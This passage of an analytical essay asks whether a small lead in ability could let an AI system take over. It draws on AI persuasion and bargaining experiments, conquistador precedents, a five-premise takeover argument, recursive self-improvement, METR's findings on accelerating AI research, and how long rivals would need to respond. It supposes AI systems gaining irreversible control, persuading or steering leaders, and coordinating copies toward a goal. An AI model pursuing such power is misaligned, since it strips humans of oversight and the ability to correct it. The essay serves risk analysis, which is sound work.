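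So AI could win by making more arguments, even if they were no better. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart. A human team could probably match some of the AI's advantage by preparing material in advance, but the experiment prevented this by turning off copying and pasting.

AI also did better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

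These effects mostly faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. For donations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect four and a half months later.

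Chen and colleagues also found that AI was more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 14. But the video lasted at most a minute and the AI conversation typically had seven turns, so the format may explain much of the difference.

### What small stakes and short encounters leave out

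People in these experiments had little to lose. They were haggling over $20 items, giving away part of a £1 bonus or changing an opinion without any consequences for them. Someone selling a company or deciding whether to give up an office would have more reason to think carefully, ask for advice or refuse to talk. High stakes could also favour the more intelligent side, if the decision is complicated and the other side is under pressure.

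In the main persuasion experiments, each person also heard from only one persuader. Elections and lobbying usually have persuaders on both sides, and if both use equally good AI, much of the advantage should cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then go to the companies that supply the AI, because they can decide which positions it argues for. The companies would have this influence because they control a product both sides need, even if neither side had the more persuasive model.

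Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. The participants were paid volunteers who stayed in a conversation for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a stranger. If a campaign had such a conversation with one voter in ten, and each conversation still moved opinion by 1.9 points on election day, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points, which could decide only a very close election. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most earlier studies covered public policy and used samples from Western countries, so the effects may differ elsewhere.

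The experiments also provide little evidence about long relationships. Many people now talk to the same AI system every day, and its influence could grow as they come to trust it or weaken as they get used to its arguments. In bargaining, a regular customer has time to compare prices and change suppliers, which the employees in Anthropic's market could not do. None of these experiments gave the winner lasting control over the other person or over an institution.

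## Historical conquests by small groups

In the early 1500s, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese gained lasting control over whole regions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, made the best-known argument from these cases in 2020, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering the view that an AI system could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' soldiers and wealth, knew little about the places they invaded, and often fought one another. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not by much. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world.

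In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that human groups have repeatedly used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, even though everyone involved had much the same kind of brain.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. In September, Cortés reached Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. According to the archaeologist David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food and a safe place to retreat to.

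In Tenochtitlan, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him with about twice as many men as Cortés had. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and recruited his surviving men. Both sides were Spanish and had similar weapons, so the result suggests that Cortés was either an unusually good commander or lucky.

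When Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan, its people were rising against his men. Moctezuma died, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out of the city at night with heavy losses. They had lost nearly everything they had gained and survived largely because Tlaxcala took them in. Smallpox then spread through the region and killed many people on both sides.

The final assault on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell in August.

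Spaniards therefore made up only about 1 percent of the attacking army. Suppose that each side had 80,000 native warriors and that each Spaniard, with his steel, horses and cannons, was worth ten of them. The Spaniards then raised the attackers' strength to the equivalent of 90,000 warriors against 80,000. With a decisiveness of 4, which roughly fits Clausewitz's view of battles, the attackers would win 62 percent of the time. Without native allies, the same Spaniards would win about once in 4,000 attempts.

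### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir a few years earlier, and two of his other sons had then fought a civil war. Pizarro approached the winner, Atahualpa, with promises of peace, then ambushed his followers and took him hostage. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals.

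Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He is therefore the best evidence that a small force could succeed without an epidemic. But he was not trying to conquer whole empires. The ports gave Portugal a great deal of control over trade but much less over people inland.

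### Weapons, disease and experience

The three invasions had several causes in common, but only two of the causes in the table involve what the invaders knew.

| Cause | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and ships | Steel, horses, cannons, boats | Steel, horses, guns | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
| Experience | Conquests in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean | The example of Cortés | A century of voyages and fort-building around Africa |
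| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | Epidemic before the invasion | None |
| Local divisions | Many enemies of the Aztecs | Civil war | Local rivalries |

People disagree about how large the Spaniards' technological advantage was. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, that they mostly fought with swords and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. A reader of his original post replied by quoting a military historian who puts native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and who argues that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. If he is right, the Spaniards had a very large advantage in Mexico and Peru.

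Kokotajlo's own estimate also implies a large gap. Judging from equipment alone, he would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force ten times their size. Such a force would be small compared with the empires they conquered, but beating it would take an enormous advantage per soldier. The Portuguese case fits the claim about small advantages better, although the same historian writes that no other ships in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships.

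Matthew Barnett made the main objection in the comments under the AI Impacts post, arguing that disease was the primary cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even an empire that had lost 90 percent of its people would have far outnumbered the invaders. Barnett thought this missed the main harm, because an epidemic on that scale also destroys the chain of command. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

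The order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo, who notes that smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor and fled Tenochtitlan. He adds that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that the defenders still fought hard in the final siege. However, the Spaniards lost the control they had won before the epidemic and gained lasting control only after it. In Peru, the epidemic came first and helped cause the civil war. So neither case shows that a small force could have conquered a healthy empire and kept it.

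Disease may have mattered even more after the fighting. Kokotajlo suggests that it could have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region, though he isn't sure. An ally that loses half its people to smallpox is less able to resist betrayal.

### Knowledge and intelligence

Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors succeeded mainly because of technology, but that "strategic and diplomatic cunning" also mattered. He attributes this cunning to experience rather than innate cleverness, since one small region could hardly have produced so many exceptional commanders at once. The Spaniards had dealt with unfamiliar societies before, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans. Pizarro's strategy of seizing the emperor closely resembled that of Cortés, but the Inca emperor Atahualpa apparently did not expect it.

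The Spanish had an advantage in accumulated knowledge, which differs from the cognitive edge that an intelligence test measures. Pizarro was illiterate. The Aztecs had writing and were skilled diplomats, according to a review in ICT, a Native American news outlet, of the historian Matthew Restall's work. Restall attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel, not to their enemies' greater cunning. Making steel and ships also required knowledge, but the people who used them did not have to be intelligent enough to invent them.

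A lead in knowledge can disappear once the other side learns. Kokotajlo compares the Aztecs and Incas with Japan in the 1850s, when an American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived to force the country to open to trade. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government, and its leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence and modernised, although its government fell in 1868. Kokotajlo says that the lack of an experience gap between the two sides was probably not the main reason Japan stayed independent. The Incas also learned, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, but they had much less time and still lost.

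Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI system the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. Intelligence could certainly help a newcomer learn faster. But the conquests are not evidence that it can take the place of experience, because nobody knows of any difference in intelligence between the conquistadors and the people they conquered.

### Whose conquest was it?

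Many historians object to the question of how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it misleading and reviews eight books that focus instead on why so many different groups joined forces. The most influential is Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003. Restall emphasises that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. He later regretted even the phrase "native allies", because many local leaders had started the alliances themselves.

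*Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking views that hardly anyone still holds. Restall's correction still seems useful, though, because the passage by Yudkowsky and Soares mentions the conquistadors but not their allies.

Kokotajlo thinks the role of these allies supports his argument. In his talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory attracts allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too. A reader of the talk compared this to an epidemic. Once a conquest has enough of an advantage to spread, its final size may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

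The Spaniards ended up in charge and their Tlaxcalan allies did not, which is a good reason to think the Spanish success matters even though they had help. But it doesn't show how much of that success came from Spanish skill. Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and local states often looked for partners against the strongest power. In the economic models, rivals who can combine are a danger to whoever is ahead. In Mexico the Aztecs were ahead, and the Spaniards benefited by joining the coalition against them.

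It is harder to explain why the others did not combine against the Spaniards afterwards. Carballo argues that the allies expected a different kind of victory. The region's empires usually taxed defeated states and let them run their own affairs, while Spain was starting to rule its subjects directly. The allies also could not foresee how many more people Spain might send.

Some of the Spaniards' native allies later turned on them. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya first helped the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado and then rebelled twice, the second time from 1533 to 1535. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century. Winning the war therefore gave the Spaniards much less control at first than they had later.

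### Expeditions that failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember successes. Suppose 100 expeditions each had a 2 percent chance of conquering an empire. Two would succeed on average, and someone who studied only those two might think the expeditions' advantages made success likely.

Many Spanish expeditions with similar weapons failed. Dyck covers Alvarado's attempt in the table. A Macmillan history textbook and the encyclopedia article *The Western Invasion* cover most of the others.

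| Leader | Target and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | Calusa fighters defeated the expedition and fatally wounded him |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Georgia coast, 1526 | Sickness and attacks ended the settlement |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | Nearly everyone died |
| Pedro de Alvarado | Northern Inca empire, 1534–35 | Many died in the snow, and rival Spaniards had arrived first |
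| Hernando de Soto | North America, 1539 | Found no second Peru and died on the expedition |
| Tristán de Luna | Florida, 1559 | A hurricane sank most of the ships |

Narváez landed about 300 men near Tampa Bay, according to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*. His pilot thought their destination was at most 45 miles away, but it was about 1,500 miles away by land. Only four men survived, according to The Fort De Soto Archive's *Panfilo de Narvaez*. If those four had died too, historians would know far less about the expedition, and some smaller failures have probably left no record.

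De Soto failed even though he was an experienced conquistador with more than 600 men, more than Cortés landed with and over three times as many as Pizarro had. Three further attempts to settle Florida failed between 1560 and 1563, after which the Spanish king, Philip II, stopped trying for a while.

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such successes from one small part of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and he found Afonso by predicting a third case and then looking for one. The clustering is good evidence that Europeans of the time had some advantage. It is weaker evidence about how often that advantage was enough for conquest, because he was searching for another conqueror, not a typical expedition. The cases also aren't independent, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo mentions a vague worry that the conquistadors just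 got lucky, though he finds this implausible.

Asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. But he argued that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas, so most of the failed expeditions never had a comparable target.

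Spanish success against the Aztec and Inca empires depended heavily on how those societies were organised. Both had a ruler whom millions of people obeyed, a system for collecting tribute and many subjects who resented paying it. By capturing the Inca ruler Atahualpa, Pizarro could give orders to much of an empire that he could not have defeated in open battle. De Soto had more soldiers in Florida than Pizarro had in Peru, but no chief he could have captured there had nearly as much power as Atahualpa.

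## What the evidence means for takeover arguments

The conquistadors are the best-known precedent for a takeover that starts from a small lead. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system, or a group of them, has a small lead in ability over its rivals.
2. The lead brings an advantage in many of the arenas that matter for power, such as business, politics and war.
3. The advantage compounds, because each gain makes the next one easier.
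4. Rivals cannot catch up or combine against the leader.
5. The leader gains control that humans cannot reverse.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If premise 1 is certain and each later premise has a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 24 percent chance of being true.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main gap in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
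| 1. Lead | Benchmarks, and contests between AI systems and people | Mostly covers tasks with clear answers |
| 2. Advantage | Chess, forecasting, bargaining, persuasion and careers | Low stakes, or only human competitors |
| 3. Compounding | Contest models and the speed of AI research | The models depend on their assumptions, and the best research data come from one company |
| 4. Rivals | Coalition models, conquests, AI prices and freely available models | Few historical cases, mostly famous successes |
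| 5. Control | Records of CEOs and politicians, and conquests | Covers only humans |

Most figures on AI leads compare one company with another. A company's lead gives power to the people who run the company, and it helps an AI system take over only if they lose control of the system.

### Long-term plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI systems may one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. But they doubt that this would bring much advantage in long-term strategy, such as raising a company's value over a decade. If they are right, premise 2 fails for long-term strategy, which is probably what a takeover depends on most.

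Their main reason is that large social systems are roughly chaotic, so small errors in what a planner knows grow until the forecast is useless. If those errors double every two days, a planner who starts with information 1,000 times as precise as a rival's can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. One whose information is 10 percent more precise gains less than seven hours. A small lead therefore helps very little in such a system. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, adds that there is a provably low limit on how well even a superintelligence could do some tasks.

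Barak and Edelman also argue that people would have AI on their side. They distinguish long-term strategy from short-term work, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, which others can judge on its own merits. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human CEO and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss, and the managers could check whether market share rose. An AI CEO might follow a strategy that nobody could check for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would trust it. They think AI engineers would be very valuable but an AI CEO would have little or no advantage over a human one.

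Their essay also gives a reason why long-term planning is hard to train. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding it when it succeeds. If each step of a plan has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system completes a 20-step plan 36 percent of the time but a 100-step plan only 0.6 percent of the time, so long plans give it few successes to learn from. When they wrote this, the method had worked mainly in games. Companies have since used it to train language models that reason step by step, so the obstacle was less severe than it looked. The method still works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

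The argument from chaos works best against plans fixed in advance. An AI system that revised its plans every minute might not need a ten-year forecast, just as a driver can stay on the road by watching it and steering, without predicting every bend. One reader commented that Barak and Edelman have to rule out every long-term strategy, because an AI system has to find only one that works.

Another reader questioned how Barak and Edelman divide jobs by time horizon, since scientists may pursue a research programme for decades while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. This objection weakens the support they draw from Swedish test scores, where doctors score higher than CEOs and members of parliament.

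### Authority and trust

Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains. Patel points out that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition also makes premise 2 automatically true, and therefore untestable. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract problems, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to this skill than to height. That seems wrong for business, at least, since CEOs of large Swedish companies stood out more for their intelligence scores than for their height.

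His main point is harder to dismiss. If power comes from authority and trust, an AI system has to get them from people. Companies currently make AI smarter by training it on tasks such as coding, which have little to do with gaining authority or trust.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and refer instead to capability and to power, the ability to modify one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, people who fear superintelligence expect more capable models to become more powerful almost automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent this. They expect people and organisations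 to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rate AI's potential more highly in their more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They add that people can reform such bottlenecks, so the delays may not last long.

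Authority protects people only while those who hold it make their own decisions. Cortés ruled for a time through an emperor he had taken hostage. An AI system could gain influence without force, and without being elected or appointed, by advising a president who rarely rejects its advice.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI system to outthink the world. This scenario doesn't require a single leader, so it avoids most of the difficulties with premises 3 and 4. If humans gradually lost control of the economy to thousands of automated firms, the loss would still be serious even if no firm was far ahead of the others.

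### Leaders need several strengths at once

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in test scores, about 3 standard deviations above average. Swedish leaders average at most 1 standard deviation above. One reply is that leaders need several strengths, and few people have them all.

Suppose that success depends equally on nine unrelated traits, such as intelligence, stamina and charm. People whose total is 3 SD above the mean are, on average, only 1 SD above the mean on each trait. The most successful people therefore have fairly ordinary intelligence scores, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait. The table shows how much different leads in intelligence help in this example.

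| Lead over an average person | Lead on the total |
|---|---|
| 3 SD in intelligence only | 1 SD |
| 1 SD in all nine traits | 3 SD |
| 3 SD in all nine traits | 9 SD |

Only about one person in 740 is 3 standard deviations above average, and very likely no one in history has been 9 above. So a small lead can be enough if it covers everything that matters, and breadth may be more important than a large lead in one skill.

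It is less clear whether AI's lead will be broad. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. A commenter on his essay imagines a system with a great physicist's grasp of technology and a politician's feel for people, a combination that hardly any human has. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones.

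Also, some requirements for power are not traits. No amount of charm or intelligence makes someone the legal owner of a company, whereas in the nine-trait example a high score on one trait can always make up for a low score on another. If every route to power has at least one requirement that only people can grant, a broad lead in ability is worth much less than the table implies.

### Where human evidence may mislead

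Human intelligence varies over a narrow range, and the studies of conscripts and gifted children cannot show what happens beyond it.

Barak and Edelman reply with an idea from computer science. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold, it is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. They suspect that humans passed a similar threshold with language, printing and the internet, so that humanity is now limited by its total resources and knowledge rather than by the intelligence of individuals. The crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes, they write, is that Newton lived later and could build on more discoveries. This may be right about what humanity can eventually work out, but competitions have deadlines, so a competitor who finds the right answer too late still loses.

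Four differences between people and AI systems could make the human evidence a poor guide:

- **Speed.** The authors of If Anyone Builds It compare neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times. Even if one neural spike took 1,000 transistor steps to replace, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. It would then do about 27 years of thinking in a day. They offer this as something physics allows, and it does not describe current systems.
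- **Copies.** Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents at the upper bound, if they run on cheap models, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- **Shared knowledge.** Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (pieces of words) a year, while AI systems train on about a trillion. That is about 500,000 years of a worker's reading, though their essay mistakenly puts it at 5 million. Every copy of a model starts with all of it.
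- **Coordination.** The same commenter on Patel's essay notes that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a goal together. Humans have to bring together people with different abilities and interests, and power often goes to whoever is best at doing so.

These advantages make even a slight edge more useful. In Anthropic's office market, the better model gained only a few dollars on each sale, but a company could run the same model in millions of negotiations at once. However, having that many copies is itself a large advantage. In a research race where every experiment is equally promising, a side that runs 1,000 times as many experiments as its rival wins 99.9 percent of the time, even if its researchers are no cleverer. An argument that relies on the number of copies therefore depends on having much more computing power than anyone else, rather than on a small lead in intelligence.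 Rivals with similar computing power could run just as many copies.

Copies also share their weaknesses. A trick that beats one copy of a Go program will beat all of them, and a flawed plan may fail everywhere at once. Copies that work for different owners may not pursue the same goals.

In other ways, human evidence probably makes AI's position look stronger than it is. A clever person can own property, stand for office and quit a job, but an AI system generally has none of these rights and runs on hardware that somebody else can switch off. High scores in human studies also come partly from diligence and family background, which themselves help people's careers. An AI system with a high benchmark score would not get the same help.

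### From a small lead to a vast one

Many takeover arguments use a small lead only as a starting point. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines what happens if an AI system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on the returns from reinvesting intelligence in this way. He compares these returns to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces.

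Suppose a system first improves by one unit, and each improvement leads to another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, the total improvement never exceeds 2 units, and if k is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and each improvement is twice as large as the one about seven rounds earlier. When k is close to 1, a small difference in k therefore has a large effect on the total improvement.

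The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves by rewriting its own software might go through many rounds before one that needs new chip factories completes its first.

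Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist then achieve only slightly more than one.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** AI speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total. People have some time to react.
- **Explosion (k far above 1).** The first system that can keep improving itself pulls away from everyone else.

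The main argument for an intelligence explosion is that an AI system could use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do. Yudkowsky adds that human evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each substantial gain in intelligence. Barak and Edelman object that AI performance seems to depend heavily on computing power, in which case a system could not improve itself for long without getting more hardware.

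Human careers and chess results are nearly irrelevant to this dispute. In the explosion case, the small lead first grows into a vast lead in ability, and only then brings power. A vast lead would make premise 2 much easier to accept, since a weak player may lose to a strong enough opponent even with an extra queen.

How much it helps to be first depends on whether progress speeds up. The table gives an invented example of two AI developers, one three months behind the other. For both, the first doubling of ability takes 12 months. The table compares three cases, in which each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the same time, or half as long, and shows how far ahead the leader is after one, three and five doublings.

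| Time per doubling | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long each time | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Always 12 months | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Half as long each time | 19% | 100% | 376% |

In the last row, the leader ends up nearly five times as capable as a rival that is still only three months behind. The leader needs no advantage except an earlier start. The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

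### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The best data so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

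METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before on the main benchmark measure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

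This is fairly good evidence that AI research now feeds back into itself. Whether each speed-up will lead to a bigger one is a separate question. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the report similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

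A post by Thomas Kwa, whose conclusions others at METR dispute, describes one such bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can only double their output. Coding ten times as fast would multiply output by 1.8. The limit rises if AI also gets better at the other half, such as choosing which ideas to test.

AI is still weak at some of that other work. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's speed even if it can't lead a project.

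For premise 3, the more serious limitation is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If every leading company has sped up equally, their leads over each other are the same in months, but the gaps in ability still grow. If the pace has doubled, a rival six months behind is missing as much progress as a rival a year behind used to.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The company therefore seems to think rivals could copy part of its lead if they knew how it worked. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a growing lead in time. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed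 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Falling prices and fast followers

A lead in AI ability loses much of its commercial value within months. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI showing that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47 percent a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

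Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent in a quarter. Something that costs $100 when AI first manages it would cost about $34 three months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. If so, a company that is slightly ahead has high earnings for a short time and then needs a better model to get ahead again.

Cheaper AI helps the leading companies as well as the followers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that it protects the leaders from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best models that companies sell. The full gap is larger because the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models.

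How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the task. If a government needs software good enough to find the weaknesses in its computers, last year's best model may be enough, and a lead that others close within a year gives no lasting power over that government. When only relative strength counts, as in trading against other AI systems, the leader keeps its advantage as long as it stays ahead, however cheap older models become.

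A lead can also compound through revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better models. It reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple each year relative to OpenAI's. This difference in growth rates cannot last long, because growing tenfold a year for five years would multiply revenue by 100,000. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the difference comes from having better models. Revenue is only a partial step towards control, because customers can leave.

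### Time to respond

Rivals who are behind can still stop a leader by combining, if they have time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to think they may have little time. It estimates that the efficiency of running AI models improves about 10-fold a year and that the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent.

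If AI systems were doing as much research as humans at the start of a year, total research effort would therefore be about 13 times as large by the end. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade, though gains would probably be slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development. The estimate covers all AI systems together, so progress could speed up this much without any one system getting ahead of the others.

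People would not speed up as much. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

Suppose a group of countries is together twice as strong as a leading AI system but needs six months to agree on a response, and the group's strength stays the same during that time. If the AI system's strength doubles every year, the group is still well ahead when it acts. If it doubles every three months, the AI system is by then twice as strong as the whole group. Premise 4 could therefore become true just because negotiations are slow.

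Some defences can be prepared before anyone knows which AI system might become dangerous. The Forethought paper recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI, so that no one gets far ahead. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software that is provably secure against certain attacks, which would also protect against human criminals.
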